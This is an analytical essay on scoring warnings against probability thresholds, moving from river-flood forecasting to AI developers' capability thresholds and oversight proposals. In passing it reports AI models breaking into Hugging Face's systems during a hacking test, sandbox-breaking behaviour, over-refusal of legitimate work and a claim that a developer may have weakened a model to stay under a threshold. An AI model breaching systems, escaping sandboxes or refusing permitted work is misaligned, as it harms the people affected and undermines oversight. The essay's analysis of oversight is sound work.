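None of these studies paid people by a threshold score for issuing warnings, but an experiment that did would be fairly simple. As in the dice experiment in Burkina Faso, participants could face events with known probabilities, such as 5%, 15%, 25% and 40%. The experimenters would tell everyone to warn above 20%, then pay some by the threshold score, some by a plain count of mistakes and some a flat fee. Because they would know each event's probability, they could identify every warning at 15% and every failure to warn at 25% as a departure from the directive.

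Experimenters could then charge some participants a fixed amount for each warning and check whether the effective threshold rises to t + b/w. Small departures near 20% would be hard to interpret, since they cost participants little and could be careless mistakes. If a group mostly stayed silent at 40% even though the charge was small, that would be much stronger evidence against the theory. Even a successful result would leave some doubt about professional forecasters, who may care more about their reputations and jobs than the payments.

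## How many cases does it take to tell an honest forecaster from a biased one?

Suppose two river forecasters always agree on the chance of a flood, but one obeys the directive and the other is biased towards silence. On a day when they put that chance at p, above the threshold t, only the obedient one warns. The silent forecaster's penalty is then 1 − t higher than her colleague's if the river floods and t lower if it doesn't. On average, her penalty is p − t higher.

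On any single day, however, the difference is either 1 − t or −t, which are one point apart. Its standard deviation is therefore √(p(1 − p)), which is usually much larger than p − t.

Over n independent days, luck moves the average difference by about √(p(1 − p)/n), its standard error. Analysts commonly want an average at least two standard errors from zero before they dismiss luck as the explanation. The expected difference reaches that size when

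n = 4p(1 − p) / (p − t)².

| Belief | Mandated threshold | Cases needed | Events expected in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 84 | 25 |
| 22% | 20% | 1,716 | 378 |
| 2% | 1% | 784 | 16 |
| 0.02% | 0.01% | about 80,000 | 16 |

Even with this many cases, the observed average would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. The agency would need about twice as many cases for the average to reach two standard errors four times in five.

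The third row uses the asteroid network's 1% rule. The network first had to apply that rule in early 2025, so it won't have 784 such cases soon. The last row might describe dams. An agency that watched 500 dams, each with a 0.02% chance of failing in a given year, would need 160 years of records.

When the belief is twice the threshold and both are small, the formula always gives about 16 events. The number of disasters matters more than the number of days. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) makes this point in its subtitle, "the number of exceedances is the sample size". Another score would not shorten the wait. If the belief is the same on every day when the two forecasters disagree, the only useful evidence from those days is the share on which the river flooded, and the threshold score already compares that share with t.

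### Why real records reveal less

The calculation counts only the days when the two forecasters act differently. In the record of 1,000 days described earlier, a forecaster with a $1,000 stake in each warning would wrongly stay silent on the 60 days when the chance was 25%. The agency would need 300 such days to detect this, or about 5,000 days in all, which is nearly 14 years. In the New South Wales rainfall comparison by Taggart and colleagues, both systems gave no warning at least 98% of the time, and the 95% interval for the difference in their scores was so wide that either system could have been almost a fifth better.

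Cases also tend to cluster. A wet week raises the river for several days, and one storm can soak dozens of towns. If each day's score difference has a correlation of 0.5 with the next day's, 0.25 with the day after that, and so on, the agency needs three times as many days, or 252 instead of 84. The usual way to compare two forecasters is the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average score difference by its standard error. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes versions that allow for such correlations. Even ideal forecasts made several days ahead need these versions, because forecasts for neighbouring days miss the same late developments.

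Short records tend to favour forecasters who stay silent. Under a rule to warn at 1%, consider two forecasters who both put the chance of an event at 2% on each of 30 occasions, but only one of whom issues the required warnings. There is a 55% chance that no event occurs, which leaves the silent forecaster with no penalty and the obedient one with a penalty of 0.3. Every score difference is then identical, so the estimated standard error is zero and a careless analyst could declare the silent forecaster better with complete confidence. Something similar seems to happen in finance. When *Comparing tail forecasts* applied Diebold–Mariano tests to models of extreme stock market losses, 250-day windows mostly favoured the less cautious model, and the remaining days often contradicted that ranking.

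An agency that tests the record every month and stops at the first result that suggests bias will accuse honest forecasters too often. It can instead use an *anytime-valid* test, which keeps the chance of a false accusation below a set limit however often the agency checks, but the number of floods still limits what the test can detect. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends checking beforehand whether the expected data could distinguish the forecasts. Its simulations include 2,000 to 20,000 cells, each with a 0.1% chance of an event, or 2 to 20 expected events in total.

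Finally, the agency will rarely have a second forecaster with the same beliefs. A real second forecaster will know either more or less about the river than the first, and that difference in knowledge can easily hide a bias.

### Judging forecasters only after a disaster

Reviewing forecasters only after a disaster gives them a reason to predict disaster every time, though an agency might be tempted to do this because quiet days seem to reveal little. In the 1,000-day record, the obedient forecaster missed 18 of the 65 floods, so her penalty on flood days alone is 14.4. It would have been zero if she had warned every day. Over the whole record, however, her penalty is 25, while constant warning would have brought it to 187.

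Lerch and colleagues call this the *forecaster's dilemma* and show it with 10,000 simulated outcomes that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster knew the predictable part of each outcome, which accounted for a third of the variance. Another knew only the long-run average. An "extremist" had the same information as the first forecaster but added 2.5 to every forecast.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
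|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Knows only the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist scores by far the worst overall but the best on the extreme cases. This happens only when outcomes are hard to predict. With a strong enough signal, the well-informed forecaster scores best on both measures.

The same mistake can distort comparisons of real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of American inflation from 1985 to 2011. When they scored only the roughly 10% of quarters with the highest inflation, all four appeared to predict inflation a year ahead better than inflation in the current quarter. They also cite Denrell and Fang's study of economists surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal*, which found that those who predicted extreme outcomes better tended to do worse overall.

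Doubling the penalties on flood days is a milder version of the same mistake. It lowers the effective threshold for warnings, and it also distorts published probabilities. If the Brier score is doubled on flood days, a forecaster who believes the probability of a flood is p does best to publish 2p/(1 + p). On Monday, that means publishing 26% instead of 15%.

Forecasters can face severe pressure to warn. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. A scientist who expects to be tried after any disaster they didn't warn about, but to face no consequences after a false alarm, has a reason to warn too often.

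In *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, Tichy (2023) recommends grouping cases by what the forecaster predicted instead of by what happened. The river forecaster's probabilities in the 1,000-day record were perfectly calibrated, but they averaged 47% on days when the river flooded and about 4% on days when it didn't, so she might seem to have underestimated the floods. If the agency instead takes the 60 days when she said 25%, it finds 15 floods, exactly the share she forecast.

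Grouping by forecast removes the bias but still requires many cases. If a forecaster reports 19% whenever she believes 22%, the agency would need about 760 such days for the excess of floods to reach two standard errors.

### Scores that concentrate on dangerous outcomes

An agency may have good reason to care more about forecasts of dangerous floods than about forecasts of ordinary river levels. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, shows how easily its choice of cases can go wrong. He imagines an agency comparing two systems, A and B, by their squared errors in forecasting heavy hourly rain:

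| Cases the agency scores | How a system can exploit the choice |
|---|---|
| At least 20 mm fell | B forecasts as if 20 mm were certain to fall |
| A or B forecast at least 20 mm | B forecasts 20 mm to include a case it expects to win |
| A, B or the observation reached 20 mm | B can still use 20 mm to include such a case |
| A forecast at least 20 mm | A never forecasts more than 19.9 mm, so the agency has nothing to compare |

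The alternative is to keep every day in the record and choose which river heights count. If the forecaster gives a probability P(z) that the river will pass each height z, the agency can calculate a Brier score at every height and add them up with a weight w(z):

∫ w(z) (P(z) − o(z))² dz,

where o(z) is 1 if the river passed that height and 0 if it didn't. With equal weights, this is the *continuous ranked probability score*. With unequal weights, it is a *threshold-weighted* score. Here the thresholds are river heights, not probabilities of a flood. The score is proper because the agency sets the weights in advance and they do not depend on the outcome.

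For example, the agency might give a weight of 1 to heights between 4 and 6 metres and ignore the rest. Suppose the river peaks at 2 metres. A forecaster who gave it a 5% chance of passing each height in that range has a penalty of 0.05² × 2 = 0.005, while an alarmist who gave 60% has a penalty of 0.72. The score therefore still penalises false alarms on days when the river stays low. In *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*, Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022) interpret a score that counts only heights above 4 metres as the ordinary score after raising every lower value, in both the forecast and the observation, to 4 metres.

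Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to do the same for forecasts of a single number. Taggart found one by splitting squared error into two parts, each consistent for a forecaster told to report the mean. If the dividing line is at a, the upper part is:

| | Outcome y below a | Outcome y above a |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast x below a | 0 | (y − a)² |
| Forecast x above a | (x − a)² + 2(x − a)(a − y) | (x − y)² |

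The lower part is the rest of the squared error. If a is 4 metres, a forecast of 5 metres followed by a peak of 3 metres has a squared error of 4, of which 3 belongs to the upper part and 1 to the lower part.

Taggart tested the split on 10,000 simulated cases in which system A was more accurate than system B for low values and less accurate for high ones. Their total squared errors, 4.14 for A and 4.02 for B, did not differ significantly. But the part of the error above the dividing line was clearly lower for B (1.36 against 3.53), and the part below it was clearly lower for A (0.61 against 2.65).

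Threshold weighting removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it doesn't make up for having few disasters in the data. In the simulation with the extremist, a threshold-weighted score for the top 5% of the range was 0.575 for him, 0.018 for the well-informed forecaster and 0.019 for the forecaster who knew only the average. The extremist did far worse than the other two, but the well-informed forecaster did only slightly better than the one who knew only the average.

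Lerch and colleagues also compared forecasts on samples of 100 observations and found that threshold weighting did not consistently make the better forecast easier to identify. When one forecast understated how often extreme values occur, raising the threshold eventually made the tests favour it. If no observation exceeds the threshold, the forecast that gave the least probability to values above it scores best.

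### The limit on assessing tails

Scoring cannot assess some forecasts about extremes, even with unlimited data. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves this for features such as the highest possible flood and the *tail index*, which describes how quickly the probability of a flood shrinks as its size increases.

Suppose one model of the river has a maximum of 8 metres and another a maximum of 12. A forecaster who gives the second model any chance, even 0.1%, must report 12 metres as the highest possible flood. If a score always made the true maximum the only best report, reporting 8 would have to score better than reporting 12 when she is certain of the first model, and worse when she is certain of the second. The expected score of each report changes linearly with her confidence in the second model, so at some point in between, the two reports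 must score equally. But she still gives the second model some chance at that point, so 12 should be the only best report, and no such score can exist.

Asking for the whole probability distribution does not solve the problem. If the first model is true and she mixes in 0.1% of the second, her probability that the flood passes any given height is wrong by at most 0.001. This worsens her expected Brier score at that height by no more than 0.000001, even though her highest possible flood is wrong by 4 metres. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that, under any proper score, forecasts with very different tails can have arbitrarily close expected scores. A strictly proper score still gives the true forecast the better expected score, but the margin may be too small to matter.

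The theorem does not affect a directive to warn when the chance of the river passing six metres is above 1%, because that is the probability of a stated event. It does not rule out scoring a high quantile either, such as the level that the river has a 1% chance of passing. Scores also exist for the average outcome beyond such a level, if the forecaster reports the level too. But if a directive is to warn whenever the worst possible flood exceeds ten metres, no score strictly rewards an honest report of that maximum. An agency should replace that directive with one that states a height and a probability.

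### An incentive that leaves no evidence

A score can give the forecaster the right incentive even when the agency can't realistically collect enough cases to show that she disobeyed. The incentive depends on what she expects when she decides whether to warn, and she already knows her own belief, so the agency needs a long record only to prove whether she obeyed.

Under the 0.01% rule with a weight of $10,000 per point, a false alarm costs the forecaster $1 and a miss costs $9,999. If she believes the probability is 0.02%, she expects to lose about $1 by warning and $2 by staying silent, so she should warn even in the first case. The agency would need some 80,000 cases to detect that she was staying silent instead.

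The same small margin makes the incentive easy to outweigh. If she gains just over $1 by avoiding a warning, that is enough to keep her silent. To outweigh a gain of $500 at the same belief, the agency would need a weight of more than $5 million per point, and a single miss would then cost her about that much. More frequent proxy events could provide more evidence, but only about her forecasts of the proxy.

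The incentive also disappears if the agency doesn't charge her for each penalty. Suppose it only replaces any forecaster whose record is significantly worse than a rival's. Over 1,000 cases, each with a 0.02% chance of disaster, there is an 82% chance that no disaster occurs. If none occurs, a forecaster who never warned will have a perfect record, slightly better than that of a rival who obeyed every time.

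## Which AI reports contain a warning threshold that can be scored?

Companies that build advanced AI models regularly publish warnings about what those models can do. Scoring such a warning the way the agency scores the river forecaster requires a stated probability, an event defined clearly enough that people can later agree whether it happened, a date for checking, and an action that follows from the warning. Few published reports have all four. Developers commit to actions but rarely give probabilities. Public forecasters do give them, but their forecasts don't commit anyone to act.

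### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes when the maker of ChatGPT will add safeguards to its models. It sets two capability thresholds, or levels of ability that call for safeguards, in each of three areas:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering without human intervention |
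| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

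A model rated High needs safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI has committed to halting further development until it has specified adequate standards.

These thresholds define the event, like the six-metre mark on the river, but don't set how probable it must be before someone warns, as the forecaster's 20% does. The framework describes that probability only in words. OpenAI tests any new deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold, which one reader might take to mean 5% and another 25%. It starts work on safeguards if a system "appears likely" to cross one. An internal advisory group then uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether the model has crossed it, and the company's leaders can reject the group's recommendations.

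OpenAI also wants tests with "high precision and high recall", which means a low false alarm ratio and a high hit rate. As with weather warnings, these aims do not determine a threshold.

### From a precaution to a declaration

In November 2025, OpenAI published a system card, or safety report, for a programming model called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The company judged the model to be below High in cybersecurity but expected later models to cross that threshold "in the near future". That happened less than three months later, but "the near future" has no end date, so OpenAI could have defended the same forecast if it had taken two years.

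On 5 February 2026, OpenAI treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity for the first time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out. The model was the first to pass all three of OpenAI's cyber tests, which cover hacking puzzles, finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary for High but not sufficient, because real targets are messier and have defenders.

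The web test shows how close such judgements can be. It measures whether a model succeeds consistently, and OpenAI had previously found GPT-5.2-Codex not consistent enough for High. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% on the test and the new model scored 90%, a difference of about three attempts out of 102 (34 challenges with three attempts each). If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 percentage points, so chance could easily explain it. The test was only part of the evidence, though.

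In *Model Evaluation*, however, the outside security company Irregular found GPT-5.3-Codex "materially similar" to its predecessors. The model scored 86% on small network security tasks but completed none of the longer attack scenarios. Irregular described High as a "conservative deployment posture".

The next declaration concerned Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring for risky actions whenever the model was used as an agent.

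On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI dropped the qualification. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the model meets the Critical threshold. In expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them to take control of the computer running it. It also found several flaws in an operating system and used them to gain full control from an ordinary account. On a test with 20 recently disclosed flaws in browser software, it found and used two more that nobody had reported.

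This is strong evidence of ability, but it is harder to tell whether it meets the written definition, which requires working attacks "of all severity levels" in "many" critical systems. The definition gives no number for "many", and OpenAI's published examples involve browsers and an operating system. Two careful judges could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the event occurred.

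### What a number would add to "cannot rule out"

When a developer adds safeguards because it cannot rule out a capability, it is warning at a low probability that it has not stated. The phrase fits a belief of 2% as well as one of 40%. The implied view of the harms differs greatly:

| If the developer warns above | It treats a miss as this many times as bad as a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 2% | 49 |
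| 5% | 19 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 40% | 1.5 |

As worded, the phrase also sets no minimum likelihood, like the bottom row of the Met Office's matrix. Read literally, it would require a warning for almost every new model. OpenAI evidently uses some minimum, since it assessed earlier models as below High. Readers can't tell what that minimum is, and two cautious declarations are too few to infer it from.

A probability stated on each date would show how much the evidence changed between 7 August and 1 September. Suppose OpenAI had put the chance that Astra was Critical at 30% on 7 August. If Astra turned out to be Critical, that forecast would have a Brier penalty of 0.49, compared with 0.9025 for a forecast of 5%. If it didn't, the penalties would be 0.09 and 0.0025. With forecasts for many models, readers could check whether about 30% of the models given a 30% chance turned out to be Critical.

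Stating the threshold as a number would be even more useful. If the rule were to add safeguards above 10%, a developer who added them at 11% should expect a false alarm about eight times in nine, so a false alarm would not embarrass anyone who followed the rule. Without a stated threshold, critics can call the same decision reckless or alarmist.

One advantage of using capability as the event to be scored is that preventing a cyberattack need not make the warning look false, because safeguards don't change what the underlying model could do without them. The disadvantage is that OpenAI currently decides both whether to warn and whether the event occurred, so in August it was forecasting a judgement that it would make itself in September.

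### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it decided that the model had not crossed CB-2.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi quotes some of the evidence. Teams of specialists used the model on demanding research problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was a poor judge of which ideas were new. thezvi agrees with Anthropic's decision, but objects that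 nobody knows which result would have reversed it. This is a serious problem for scoring, because no one can check a forecast of crossing CB-2 if Anthropic cannot specify beforehand what would count.

Its threshold for AI research looks more precise. It applies where Anthropic would "observe or expect" AI to double the company's rate of research progress. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it believed that using the model internally did not double progress. According to thezvi, the company acknowledged in an investor filing one day after the release that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed. Since "expect" has neither a probability nor a deadline, the company could have declared the threshold met at almost any time.

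METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had just spent 11 weeks investigating the question. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. thezvi cites a similar estimate of 1.88. Of 100 repeated fits to the data, 32 gave a figure of 2 or more, so thezvi argues that Anthropic could not rule out having crossed the threshold.

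If 32% were the probability of a doubling, a 20% threshold would require a declaration but a 50% threshold would not. thezvi is applying the standard that OpenAI used for Astra in August, while Anthropic reported what it thought more likely than not. They disagree at least partly about the warning threshold, which neither has stated as a number. The 32% reflects uncertainty about a trend in test scores, and some of that trend may have causes other than Anthropic's use of AI, so 32% is not quite the right probability to compare with a threshold.

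METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) takes a similar position on Anthropic's mid-July models. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but calls it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't check this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors.

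Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses words to say how likely many of its claims are. For example, it calls "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" "very unlikely", which roughly means that the models probably do not have hidden, harmful aims across most situations. An agency can score such words if each one stands for a stated probability range, as "likely" did for thunderstorms in Australia. But the agency also needs to observe the outcome, and misalignment that stays unknown would never be recorded.

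### Laws and codes of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring forecasts that an agency could score. Developers who sign its safety chapter must define risk tiers by what a model can do and describe the safeguards each tier would need. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached.

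Under the code, developers can give these estimates as ranges of dates or as probability distributions. If a developer gave a 20% chance of reaching the next tier by the end of 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028, an agency could score both figures, recording the outcome as "not yet" until the model arrived. But a developer could also comply by writing only "2027 to 2029", and nobody could tell whether that range was meant to contain the true date half the time or nearly always. Developers are also asked for the probability and severity of harm from each model, but can answer in words such as "unlikely". Neither estimate has a probability above which the developer must act.

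California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The law doesn't specify how probable the harm must be for the risk to count as "material". Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but they choose the thresholds themselves. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A cautious lawyer might still prefer "we cannot rule it out" to "12%", since the vaguer statement is harder to prove wrong.

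The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 gave a clearer instruction. It barred developers from deploying a model if that would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. However, it did not give a number for "unreasonable". Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

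### Numerical limits and forecasts without a rule

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses how a developer could use numerical limits. In its example, an AI system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Such a limit directly sets the maximum acceptable risk, and a developer who agreed to stop above it would have a warning directive in the full sense.

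They think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to use the limits that way yet, so they recommend that developers use risk limits to help choose capability thresholds and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. This seems reasonable, but it hides the number that could be scored. If a company concludes that a certain skill would push the risk above 1% and publishes only the skill, outsiders can check whether the model has it but not whether 1% was right. Even a published limit would be hard to test if it concerned rare disasters.

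By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute has published probabilities but no rule for when to warn. In 2025, it asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 forecasters with strong track records, to estimate the risk of epidemics caused by people, deliberately or by accident. The median expert put the annual chance of one that killed more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a leading team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell to 0.4% if safeguards were also in place.

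The study did not include a rule for when to act, but a rule that required tighter safeguards whenever the annual risk exceeded 1% would have been triggered by that capability. The institute also asked when AI would reach the capability, and those forecasts are easier to score than forecasts of the epidemic. Most participants expected it after 2030, but tests indicated that a model released in April 2025 already had it. A government that had waited for these forecasters to say the capability was imminent would have waited too long.

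The reports compare as follows:

| Report | Probability | Event | Date | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | In words | Partly defined | None | Safeguards, or a halt in development |
| OpenAI's "cannot rule out" declarations | Low but unstated | Partly defined | Day of the declaration | Safeguards and some pauses |
| OpenAI's September declaration on Astra | Unstated, presumably high | Partly defined | Day of the declaration | Stronger safeguards, restricted access |
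| Anthropic's decision on CB-2 | None | No deciding result named | Day of the decision | Safeguards if crossed |
| Anthropic's AI research threshold | None | Doubled progress, hard to measure | Now or at some future time | Duties under its safety policy |
| EU code of practice | Optional | Tiers that developers define | Estimated for the next tier | Safeguards for each tier |
| California's SB 53 | None | Harm defined | None | Left to developers' frameworks |
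| New York's RAISE Act, June 2025 text | "Unreasonable" | Harm defined | None | No deployment |
| Koessler and colleagues' proposed limits | Yes | Yes | Depends on the limit | Mainly indirect |
| Forecasting Research Institute's epidemic study | Yes | Yes | A single year | None |

More recent proposals have not filled the gap. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI called on leading developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity would give the thresholds an objective scale, as metres do for the river, but it would not show how likely harm is at any point on that scale.

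### Reasons to declare late

A developer has a large stake in its own warnings because they can delay its products. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" to the company's research. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. New monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

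The Astra finding caused only part of the disruption. The two-week pause followed an incident in July, when other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. But the finding clearly had some effect, since OpenAI extended the monitoring to all use of Astra with software tools once it had concluded that the model might be Critical. In November, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its safety requirements were slowing its releases, and gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back.

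Strict safeguards also affect customers, because the model refuses some legitimate work. Anthropic has repeatedly tried to reduce these refusals. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85% to reduce false positives. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic considers the safeguards equally robust. These changes suggest that imprecise filters cause a good part of the problem. As the filters improve, developers should have less reason to avoid a declaration.

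Competition may matter more. One stated purpose of OpenAI's November proposal is to keep cautious companies from being at a commercial disadvantage. OpenAI's framework also lets it relax its safeguards, under several conditions, if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Nobody currently scores developers' declarations, so the score's weight, w, is zero, and only the law, their consciences and their reputations counter these stakes.

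Evidence that a developer declared late is thinner. After the Hugging Face attack, an expert told Fortune (2026) that on a plain reading the models involved had already met the Critical standard. The models had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about this, and Fortune noted that the standard's vague wording left room for dispute. OpenAI later said it had assessed its earlier models as High.

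The developer can also affect the event itself. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released one. thezvi thinks Anthropic may have deliberately weakened the model to stay under the threshold, but offers no direct evidence. If a company weakened a dangerous model to avoid a declaration, that might be a good outcome, provided it didn't keep using the stronger version internally.

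### Reasons to declare early

The simplest reason is caution, since a missed capability could contribute to a disaster, while an unnecessary declaration mostly wastes time. When OpenAI judges whether a model has crossed a biology threshold, it counts refusals to answer as successes, so that refusals don't make the model appear less capable than it is. OpenAI also seems to have been cautious when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, especially since Irregular found the model little better than earlier ones.

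A declaration can also bring publicity, because calling a model dangerous implies that it is powerful, which may attract customers and investors. Axios published *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) after OpenAI gave it the news first. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, with a Critical rating, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* lists the achievements that OpenAI announced with the model, including finding 81 serious, previously unreported flaws in the Firefox browser. Both the rating and the achievements make the model more appealing to people who buy security tools.

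None of this shows that OpenAI exaggerated. The company says it announced the August finding to be transparent, and an honest company might have given the same news to the same outlet.

Investors don't necessarily punish caution either. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay a precaution and said no incident had prompted it. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company's shares were up 8%. Anthropic had only recently listed its shares, and many things move a new stock, so one rise is weak evidence that investors approved of the delay, but it does count against the assumption that every delay costs a developer money.

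## How would scored warnings of AI risk work?

Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes that AI systems forecast disasters from inside the companies that build AI, and that a regulator step in when the forecasts pass a set level. The plan has six steps:

1. A government agency or its contractor builds several forecasting systems, called evaluators, on top of leading AI models.
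2. Every leading developer gives the evaluators read-only access to its code, training runs and research notes.
3. Each evaluator separately forecasts the chance of specified disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the developer carries on with its plans.
4. The agency combines the figures for different dangers by a rule it has fixed beforehand, such as taking the highest.
5. If the result passes the threshold, the agency intervenes, most naturally by pausing further development while people carry out an audit.
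6. Work resumes once the forecast chance of disaster after resuming has fallen for a fixed period.

Many existing proposals call for action only after a model demonstrates a dangerous ability. Abaluck objects that tests may measure the wrong abilities, or detect the dangerous ones too late.

The questions have to be as precise as a betting contract. In Abaluck's example, OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The evaluators forecast whether an AI-assisted biological incident will kill at least a million people by June 2029, and whether access to GPT-7 will be a substantial cause of it. The last condition would be the hardest to settle, because investigators would have to determine what the attackers could have done without the model.

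Such disasters are too rare to show whether an evaluator forecasts well, so the evaluators would also forecast events that happen more often, such as release dates, the test results of unreleased models and minor security incidents. They would have to prove themselves against human forecasters before the agency relied on them.

Abaluck leaves the threshold to a separate analysis, saying only that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would demand immediate action. As a mandated threshold, 10% would imply that missing an extinction is only nine times as bad as an unnecessary intervention, so he presumably means it as an upper limit. Taking the highest figure can also understate the total risk. If there were ten independent dangers, each with a 9% chance, the headline figure would be 9%, but the chance of at least one disaster would be 61%.

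The proposal also does not specify a scoring rule for the evaluators. Abaluck uses the Brier score to compare existing AI forecasters, but that score alone does little to deter evaluators from slightly misstating a probability near the threshold.

### A worked example

Suppose an agency asks forecasters on 1 January 2027 whether the best model a developer has trained by 30 June will complete at least 12 of 20 simulated attacks on a company network without human help. An outside laboratory will run the test on 30 June. Forecasters must warn if they think the probability is at least 20%. A warning obliges the developer to tighten its security but not to slow its training, so the warning doesn't affect the answer.

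Three forecasters have the same information and all put the chance at 10% on 1 January, 30% on 1 March and 60% on 1 May. On each date, they each publish a probability and decide whether to warn. The agency pays each of them $20,000 per date, minus $10,000 for each point of the combined score (the Brier score of the probability plus the threshold score of the warning).

The honest forecaster publishes what she believes and warns in March and May. The late forecaster does the same, except that in March she publishes 19% and does not warn. The over-eager forecaster differs from the honest one only in January, when she publishes 25% and warns.

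| Forecaster | Expected pay, January | Expected pay, March | Expected pay, May | Total if the model succeeds | Total if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | $18,300 | $16,500 | $16,800 | $37,400 | $51,400 |
| Late | $18,300 | $15,379 | $16,800 | $27,739 | $53,939 |
| Over-eager | $17,075 | $16,500 | $16,800 | $47,875 | $48,875 |

The late forecaster gives up an expected $1,121 in March, $1,000 for staying silent and $121 for reporting a false figure. The over-eager forecaster gives up an expected $1,225 in January. Neither can expect to gain from deviating on the day she does so.

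However, the over-eager forecaster earns the most if the model succeeds, and the late one earns the most if it fails. An agency that renewed only the best-paid forecaster's contract after this question would drop the honest one either way. It would need about 84 independent questions like the one in March before it could distinguish the late forecaster's silence from luck.

The agency must also require an answer on every date. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 can expect to worsen it by answering any question with a probability between 10% and 90%, even if she knows the exact probability. If the agency judged these three by their average Brier score and let them choose when to answer, they might answer in January and skip March and May, when the directive requires a warning.

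### A developer that warns about itself

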